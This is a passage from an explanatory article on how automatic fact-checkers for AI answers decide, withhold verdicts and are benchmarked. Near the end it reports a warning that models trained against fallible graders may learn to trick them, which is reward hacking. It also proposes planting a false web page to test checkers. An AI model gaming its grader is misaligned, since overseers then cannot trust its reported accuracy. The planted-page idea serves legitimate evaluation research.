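| No evidence found | Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the first nationwide one since independence | The search found nothing either way, and where the checker looked | A different kind of source, such as old newspapers |
| Evidence too weak | A soymilk stall opened last month, according to one post | Who published the evidence and why it falls short | A primary record |
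| Good evidence on both sides | Fasting is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes | What each side found and, if known, why they differ | New research or a narrower claim |
| No single answer | King Fahd is the world's biggest airport | Each answer, with the definition it depends on | A more precise criterion |

The standard verdict "not enough evidence" covers both searches that find nothing and searches that find only weak evidence. "Conflicting evidence" covers real disputes, but checkers may also use it for questions with no single answer because no other verdict fits. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) found that eight leading models handled questions with conflicting answers poorly.

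Vague claims may be common even in carefully built datasets. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes a small review of 20 AVeriTeC claims, 9 of which were too vague to be true or false. Four of the nine gave no date or period. More searching won't help with a claim like that, so the checker should go back and fix the criterion.

### How sure a checker should be

The standard rule for withholding comes from research on pattern recognition, in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It compares the expected cost of a verdict with the cost of withholding it. Suppose a wrong verdict costs *c*, withholding costs *w*, and the more likely verdict has a probability *p* of being right. Giving that verdict costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is less than *w* when

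*p* > 1 − *w*/*c*

If a wrong verdict is five times as bad as withholding one, the checker needs to be at least 80% sure (1 − 1/5) to give a verdict. The strong source that conflicted with three weak ones had a 73% chance of being right if the weak ones were independent, and 86% if they were copies. The checker would therefore withhold a verdict if the weak sources were independent and give one if they were copies.

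How bad a wrong verdict is, compared with withholding one, depends on what the verdict is for. If it is only twice as bad, a verdict needs just a 50% chance of being right, so a checker choosing between true and false should always decide. One kind of wrong verdict can also be worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly confirming that a drug is safe is 20 times as bad as withholding a verdict, and wrongly denying it is 5 times as bad. The checker should then confirm the claim only if the probability that it is true exceeds 95%, but can refute it once the probability that it is false exceeds 80%.

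The probability alone doesn't show which of the four states the checker is in. A claim can have a probability of 50% because the search found nothing, or because two excellent sources contradict each other. The checker therefore has to record the evidence as well as the probability.

### Whether the probabilities are any good

Chow's rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% are right, a checker that requires 80% confidence will give many verdicts it should withhold.

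Calibration can look excellent when claims are easy. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims and found that, with web search, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was about one percentage point. But the model got 93 of the 95 right, so one that always reported 98% confidence would have looked at least as well calibrated.

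Yang also built a version that could answer "uncertain". It withheld a verdict on six claims, three true and three false, and got two of the other 89 wrong. The version with plain web search also made two errors, but it gave a verdict on every claim. With a penalty of 5 points per error and 1 per withheld verdict, the version that could withhold would get 16 penalty points and the plain search version 10. Even GPT-5.4 without any search, which made three errors, would get only 15. These differences are too small to rank the systems, but they show that withholding helps little when a checker is nearly always right.

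Disputed claims are a harder test. Xu had a panel of three models judge AVeriTeC claims from evidence collected by human annotators. On 100 claims with a clear answer, the panel's confidence was off by about 7 points on average. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting, it wrongly called 28 supported or refuted, with an average confidence of 90%. Confidence barely distinguished these errors from the panel's correct verdicts on the clear claims, where it averaged 93%. A threshold of 80% would have stopped few of the 28 errors, since 24 had a confidence above 85%. Raising the threshold to 90% cut the errors to 16, but the share of clear claims that the panel decided correctly fell from 78% to 65%.

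Confidence scores can still help rank verdicts. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's confidence didn't always match its accuracy on medical questions, but its more confident answers were more likely to be right. A developer can correct for the mismatch by testing the checker on claims with known answers. If the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the rule should treat 90% as 75%. The test claims need to include disputed ones, or the correction will fail the same way the panel's confidence did.

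A separate program should apply the threshold for giving a verdict, because models may not act on their own confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models can state low confidence and still answer when the risk means they should withhold.

*Contradiction to Consensus* instead uses the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label. The system calculates this separately for each source it searches and shows readers where the model's certainty differs between sources. This may work when a model picks a label immediately, as it does there. It doesn't work when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has already determined the label by the time the model writes it. Xu tried it with gpt-oss-120b, and in 279 responses the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 99.99%.

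### Sufficient context

A checker can also test whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

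A source can be sufficient to answer a question even if its answer is wrong. For example, a page that flatly states that Pogba quit the French team is sufficient to answer whether he did. Sufficiency is therefore easy to judge without knowing the truth, but the test can't detect an unreliable source. It also can't distinguish a dispute from a search that found nothing, because contradictory text counts as insufficient.

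To test automatic labelling, the researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of these labels when its instructions included a worked example, and with 87% when they didn't. FLAMe, a smaller model, agreed with 88%. It read each context in pieces and labelled the whole context sufficient if any piece was, so it could miss an answer that depends on facts in two different pieces.

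Models declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved documents. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions; with them, it declined 52%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is expected, because retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

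The models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of those answers came from training, and others could be guessed, as with yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against automatically withholding an answer when the context is insufficient. This advice suits a chatbot better than a checker, because a correct verdict without evidence gives the reader nothing to verify.

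One method uses the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, then withholds the riskiest answers. Its largest improvement over using confidence alone was more than 10 points of accuracy on the answered questions, for Gemma 27B on one dataset. It didn't help that model on another dataset.

These models are all old, but newer ones also give verdicts without evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave models 300 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, along with only passages written for other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the dataset's label, so the models may have relied on memory or found something useful in the passages. Other verdicts relied on irrelevant passages. For example, in a version where copies of the 9B model proposed quotations and checked them, the system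 used a passage about a prank website called React 365 to refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals.

### How well checkers recognise the two labels

In the main part of the same experiment, the models received the right evidence mixed with unrelated passages. The table shows how many claims of each kind they labelled correctly:

| Model | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | Not enough evidence (45) | Conflicting (45) |
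|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

The models seem good at recognising a lack of evidence, but for the larger ones this is mostly because they withhold verdicts too often. Qwen 27B answered "not enough evidence" for 151 claims, more than half of the set. One claim said that two named men were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. Qwen 9B accepted this as support, while Qwen 27B withheld its verdict because nothing linked the named men to the event. The annotators agreed with Qwen 9B, but withholding a verdict here is defensible, particularly when a claim accuses someone of a crime.

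Qwen 9B got more claims right than Qwen 27B, 186 against 156, but it also gave more wrong verdicts, 50 against 28. If all withheld verdicts are equally bad, the 27B model is the better choice once a wrong verdict is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a withheld one. At the ratio of five used above, it is clearly better. The 27B model may have withheld more verdicts partly because the researchers developed the instructions with the 9B model and switched off reasoning for all four models.

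The "conflicting" label is much harder for checkers to predict. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), most models had an F1 score below 0.20 on this label, and several never predicted it on AVeriTeC. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second public competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on either "conflicting" or "not enough evidence".

Overall accuracy can hide this failure because both labels are rare. In Pavlíček and colleagues' work on retrieval, only 13 of a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims had either label, so a checker that never withheld a verdict could still be 87% accurate. High precision can also hide it. One method in *MiniVer-V* (2026), a test on short videos, labelled only three of 195 samples "insufficient". All three labels were correct, but the method missed about 95% of the insufficient cases.

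Instructions make a large difference to whether models recognise conflicting evidence. Xu gave four recent models a long description of "conflicting", told them not to reduce mixed evidence to a single side, and included three worked examples. The models recognised 37–72% of the conflicting claims and gave a one-sided verdict on 21–48%. When the instructions only named the four labels and briefly explained each, one-sided verdicts rose to 59–64%.

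The models can often detect a conflict that their verdict leaves out. Xu showed them the same evidence again and asked only whether it contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. They answered yes for only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the clear claims they had judged correctly. Asking this question separately before releasing a verdict could therefore catch many hidden conflicts, though it would also raise some false alarms. The question didn't work reliably with the other two models.

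### Measuring how an answer handles conflict

An AI answer can acknowledge a dispute in its wording without using a label. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether it does. Their method splits the answer into claims and compares each one with every source document separately. A language model decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and partial support counts as support. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

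- **ConflictScore-Count** is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- **ConflictScore-Ratio** takes the contradicting documents as a share of all those that support or contradict a claim, and averages this over the claims.

Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list medical exceptions. The claim "everyone should get vaccinated" has two documents on each side, so its ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. If the answer recommends vaccination but mentions the exceptions, all four documents support at least part of it and the ratio is 0. Older measures would give both versions the maximum score, because they count a claim as correct if any document supports it.

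The team tested the comparison step on 2,293 claims from existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found 90% of the conflicts and correctly reported no conflict for about 98% of the claims without one. The 98% figure overstates its accuracy, because many of the examples without a conflict contained one supporting document and two about something else. On contentious questions with real web pages, that figure fell to 84%, and to 71% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

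The researchers then had three models write short reports on 100 contentious topics from conflicting pages. About half of the claims were contested, and instructions to be balanced hardly helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the contested share fell from 51.3% to 50.4% with a brief instruction and to 50.2% with a detailed one. For Qwen3 32B, the detailed instruction raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect this partly reflects how they split the text. A report that attributes one view to A and the opposite view to B is balanced, but the method may count each half as a one-sided claim.

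Telling a model about the conflicts worked better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four models answered from search results, received feedback on the conflicts and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained most, corrected 74% of its wrong answers among the questions with a detected conflict and changed only 3% of its right ones to wrong ones. One of the four models first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several pages stated that chewing it is illegal too.

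ConflictScore gives every source equal weight, so a conspiracy website can make a well-established claim look contested. An answer can then improve its score by hedging on that claim.

### False balance and false certainty

False balance presents a settled matter as disputed, and false certainty hides a real dispute. Reducing one tends to increase the other. In Xu's experiment, Mistral Small 4 gave the fewest one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but wrongly called the most clear claims conflicting. The last two columns below estimate how many errors of each kind would occur in 100 AVeriTeC claims with the usual mix, of which 87 are clear and 6 conflicting:

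| Model | One-sided verdict on a conflicting claim | "Conflicting" on a clear claim | False certainty per 100 claims | False balance per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 5% | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 4% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 18% | 1.3 | 15.7 |

Except for Mistral Small 4, the models are worse at recognising disputes than at recognising clear answers. False balance would still be the more common error for all four, because most claims are clear. These figures come from instructions that push models towards answering "conflicting", so a checker with neutral instructions would probably make a different mix of errors.

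Having the models list the evidence on each side before judging reduced false certainty in three of them. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims but added 11 false reports of conflict on the 100 clear ones. The change would make the model worse in ordinary use.

Some of the apparent false certainty may also be reasonable disagreement with the dataset. In the review of 20 claims, one person classified three as real conflicts, another classified two, and no claim was chosen by both.

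If one contradicting page is enough to change "refuted" to "conflicting", anyone with a website can deliberately make a settled fact look disputed. The checker should therefore use "conflicting" only when the evidence on each side would be enough for a verdict on its own.

False certainty does most harm to people who fall under an exception. Xu's panel refuted, with 96% confidence, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence did refute the claim for healthy people, but it included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A verdict of "refuted" would hide that qualification from those patients, and "conflicting" could worry everyone else for no reason. The checker can avoid both problems by refuting the claim for healthy people and reporting the evidence on lung patients separately.

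## How accurate automatic checkers are

If a checker is 80% accurate, then 80% of its verdicts match a set of labels that people have made. When some of those labels are wrong, a perfect checker scores below 100%, and a checker that makes the same mistakes as the labellers scores higher than it should. Researchers use four main kinds of label:

| Standard | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
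| Crowd labels | Paid workers without special training | They may work fast and know little about the subject |
| Professional fact-checks | Journalists, whose articles researchers turn into labels | Most of the claims are false, and the checker may find the article itself |
| Expert labels | Specialists working alone | Few people are qualified, and they also miss errors |
| Revised labels | Specialists who reconsider a label when a checker disputes it | Nobody reconsiders a mistake that the checker shares |

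### Crowd labels and SAFE

Google DeepMind published SAFE, an early checker for long AI answers, in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts.
2. It sets aside facts that are irrelevant to the question.
3. For each remaining fact, it searches Google, reads the snippets and searches again if it needs more.
4. It decides whether the search results support the fact.

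According to VentureBeat, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time (72 + 0.76 × 28) and the annotators at most 79%. But they could have agreed on a mistake, and a sample of disagreements can't be used to estimate how often that happened.

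The researchers called such performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises hype, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker. The objection is fair because the result doesn't show how SAFE compares with a professional who has time to investigate, though it is good evidence that crowd labels are a weak standard.

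Another objection, from Vykopal and colleagues, is that SAFE and similar methods typically treat all retrieved sources as equally reliable. SAFE checks whether the search results support a fact, but has no separate step for assessing who published them. On the Pogba claim, it would give Mehr's snippet as much weight as the BBC's. This probably matters little for facts on which nearly all pages agree, such as the height of a famous building, but it matters much more for rumours and for subjects that only one interested party has written about.

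### Fact-checkers' verdicts and AVeriTeC

Professional fact-checkers spend longer on a claim than crowd workers, and they explain their verdicts. The AVeriTeC dataset takes its claims from their articles, and its organisers run a regular competition for automatic checkers, called a shared task. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team labelled 1,000 new claims. One annotator collected evidence from the fact-checking article and the web, wrote it up as questions and answers, and gave a verdict. Another gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the verdicts differed, two more annotators repeated the process, and if those two also disagreed, the team dropped the claim.

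This procedure removes careless labels, but it probably also removes many claims on which the evidence is mixed. Only 1.7% of the remaining claims are labelled "conflicting" and 4.2% "not enough evidence", while 71.9% are labelled "refuted". In an ordinary AI answer, by contrast, most claims are true. A checker that leans towards "refuted" therefore scores better in the competition but would reject many true claims in everyday use.

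An automatic checker may also find a published fact-check of the claim it is being tested on and copy the verdict. Vykopal and colleagues reworded their 100 debunked claims to make this less likely, yet about 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations still cited at least one fact-checking site. An assistant should use these sites when someone wants to know whether a rumour is true, but a test that allows it can't show how the assistant would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

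Information can still leak to competitors when fact-checking sites are blocked. The organisers give them a stored collection of web pages for each claim, and build it partly with search queries based on the annotators' questions and answers, which a checker on the open web doesn't have. Akhtar and colleagues tested 20 claims and found complete evidence for 6 by searching for the claim alone, compared with 19 using the full set of queries.

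The model may also have read the fact-check during training. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition, which used claims that combine text and images. The winning team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ends in January 2025, and only 22 of the 352 test claims are newer. The team scored 73% on those 22 claims and 53% on the older ones, so memorized fact-checks don't seem to have inflated its result. With so few new claims, though, the test could easily have missed an effect.

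The winning scores vary widely from year to year:

| Year | Claims | Models allowed | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Text | Any | 63% |
| 2025 | Text | Open models on one graphics processor, up to a minute per claim on average | 33% |
| 2026 | Text with images | Any | 55% |

The competition's rules changed between 2024 and 2025, so the fall in scores doesn't mean that checkers got worse. The 63% reported in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) came from a scoring method that compared the wording of the evidence. In 2025 the organisers had a language model compare the facts instead, and limited the hardware. The 2026 competition had different claims and a lower threshold for evidence.

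These scores also measure more than accuracy. In 2025 a verdict earned a point only if it was correct and the system's evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would have got 72% of the verdicts right but scored zero if it submitted no evidence. This rule rewards checkers that can justify their verdicts, but it can penalise one that reaches the right answer using different evidence from the annotators'. For example, a checker could compare drinking in South Africa with other countries using either a ranking or figures for litres per person.

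The choice of scoring method can change which system wins. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by the winning team, ranks five systems under the old and new scoring methods. The winner would have come fourth of the five under the old method. EFC, which came fifth under the new method, would have come first.

The new method's scores agree with human ratings better than the old method's did, but not closely. In 2025, they correlated at about 0.4 with human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had found. In 2026, the correlation was about 0.3, compared with 0.5 between two human raters. Small score differences between systems therefore mean little, though the top two teams in 2026 were far ahead of the rest.

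The results for each label are more useful to someone checking AI answers. In 2025 the winner scored 40% on refuted claims but only 18% on supported ones, which make up most of an ordinary answer. The 2026 winner scored 65% on supported claims and 57% on refuted ones, but zero on "not enough evidence". Its 29% on "conflicting" appears to be two claims out of seven.

### Expert labels and labels that can change

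Fact-checkers rarely write about the claims in technical research reports, so testing automatic checkers on these claims requires specialists. *DeepFact* recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields, including public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions in their own speciality, and deep research agents wrote reports answering them. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so there were apparently only five students.

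The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They made 120 of these false by inserting an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The other 23 were true and easy to verify from a cited source.

Working alone, the students correctly labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). At most 23 of their 56 mistakes were on true claims, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. They were working on their own subjects, knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests, and reported high confidence in their labels.

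The 60.8% probably understates how well they labelled ordinary claims, because someone who tends to believe what a report states will do badly on a set in which 84% of the claims are false. Only 27% of the remaining claims in the test set were unsupported. Still, a benchmark built on these first labels would have contained many mistakes. Poor human labels aren't limited to technical subjects, since the four researchers who judged CONFACT claims did no better than chance.

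Adding more experts is of limited help. In a pilot study, an expert on one branch of language-model research was slower and made more errors when checking a report on a neighbouring branch. Second annotators often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

The team's alternative is called Audit-then-Score. It treats each label as provisional and stores the reason for it:

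1. A checker gives its verdict on every claim.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the checker submits its evidence.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reason already on file and changes the label if the new case is stronger.
4. The checker receives a score based on the updated labels.

The students acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger checker. They knew that both the checkers and their own labels could be wrong, but not how good each checker was. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and 90.9%. The project took more than 400 hours of expert work. The students spent most of their time on the first labels and about a third of it on the audits.

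The first round shows where the improvement came from:

| Student's own label | Checker's verdict | Hidden claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

When the students had been right and the checker was wrong, they kept their own label in 19 of 23 cases, so they weren't just copying it. When the student and the checker were both wrong, the audit corrected none of the errors. Later rounds fixed some of the remaining errors because stronger checkers supplied better evidence, but an error that every checker shares would stay in the benchmark indefinitely.

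The researchers then scored several checkers against the revised labels, counting inconclusive claims as unsupported. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and then puts detailed follow-up questions to each one. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1 except the last:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it recognised | Cost per claim |
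|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE, which searches until it is confident | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | Not given |

Roughly 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would do at least as well as SAFE or FIRE. Both rely on short search snippets, which seldom contain the evidence for a technical claim, and they tend to answer "unsupported" when they find nothing. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepts almost every claim. Giving it a larger search budget raised its cost by more than half and lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.3%.

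DeepFact-Eval's lead is large, but it had an advantage because it was the challenger in the last two audits and so helped shape the labels. SAFE and FIRE were never used as challengers. The researchers recognise that repeated audits can pull a benchmark towards its challengers' reasoning style, and they plan a fresh expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

They also ran DeepFact-Eval on older datasets and re-examined the cases where it disagreed with the labels. On SciFact, its estimated accuracy was 84.6% before the review and 94.7% after it. On Factcheck-Bench, the review raised the figure by 11 points, to 93.0%. Some of the old labels were surely wrong or ambiguous. But rechecking only the disagreements can raise a checker's score but not lower it, because a wrong label that the checker agrees with still counts as a success. A fair review would also include a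 random sample of claims where the checker and the labels agree.

Even perfect yes-or-no labels would not capture the smoothing that Singha Roy and colleagues measured, so a checker could score 100% against them and still pass many overconfident reports.

### How AI companies grade their own models

AI companies need to check far more answers than people can read, so they use models with web access as graders. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that checks answers to typical ChatGPT prompts for major and minor factual errors. People independently judged the claims the grader extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

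A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The grader and the people disagreed on 25% of claims, far more than the share the grader marked wrong, so the exact error rates are uncertain. The inspection also has the same weakness as SAFE's sample, because it covered only disagreements. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the same grader marked all of them and some of its mistakes will cancel out.

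For a separate test on public questions, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. It listed the claims in each answer, then used a browser to check them in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. By this measure, GPT-5 with thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. This result is reassuring because a model might be expected to grade its own answers too leniently. But o3 may have missed errors in GPT-5's answers if both models had the same false information.

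These models are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a hallucination section on cases that users flagged. These cases are useful because no grader is needed to find the problem. But users can flag only the errors they notice, and a false statement with a convincing link is easy to miss.

### Errors that the answer and the checker share

Suppose an answering model writes 1,000 claims, 900 true and 100 false. It copied 60 of the false claims from inaccurate web pages and produced the other 40 by misreading a page or inventing something. These numbers and those that follow are hypothetical.

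The checker confirms 95% of the true claims and catches 90% of the errors that the model produced itself, because it finds no page that supports them. The copied errors are harder. If the checker finds the same inaccurate pages and trusts them, it catches only 20% of these errors. If it finds better pages, it catches 80%:

| | Checker trusts the same pages | Checker finds better pages |
|---|---|---|
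| True claims approved | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Model's own errors caught | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Copied errors caught | 12 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| False claims approved | 52 | 16 |
| Correct verdicts | 90.3% | 93.9% |
| Error rate the checker reports | 9.3% | 12.9% |

The checker that relies on the same pages approves more than three times as many false claims. Its accuracy is 90.3%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than a program that approved every claim would get.

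The last row is the most misleading. The worse checker estimates the error rate at 9.3%, which is closer to the true rate of 10% than the better checker's 12.9%. This is a coincidence, because the worse checker misses 52 false claims and wrongly rejects 45 true ones, and these mistakes nearly cancel. A company that compared only the overall error rates would choose the worse checker.

Comparing the checker with human labels may not reveal the problem. Suppose annotators use the same search engine, believe the same pages, and therefore mark as true the 48 copied errors that the checker approved. If they label everything else correctly, the checker disagrees with them on only 49 claims and appears to be 95.1% accurate. A review of those 49 claims would find none of the 48 shared errors. Shared errors also occurred in the *DeepFact* audit, where the student and the checker got the same 16 claims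 wrong, though not necessarily because they relied on the same pages.

The answering model and the checker can also make the same errors even when they read different pages, especially if they are the same model. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

Shared errors do more harm if a company also uses the checker in training. OpenAI's GPT-5 card warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. If the grader accepts bad pages, a model could benefit even without learning to trick it, because copying a bad page would earn the same reward as reporting a good one.

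Using a different model or search engine should reduce the overlap, but two search engines can still return copies of the same article. Requiring at least one source that has a separate origin and that the answer didn't cite would also help. This requirement shouldn't apply when the cited page is the primary record of a fact, or the checker would reject many correct claims.

Planted errors can measure a checker's accuracy if they include the kinds of error it needs to catch. *DeepFact* plants errors by altering sentences. Few if any web pages will repeat the altered versions, so these errors mainly resemble the 40 that the model produced itself. To test a checker on errors like the other 60, researchers would have to plant a false page where both the answering model and the checker can find it, then count how often the checker approves an answer that relied on that page.
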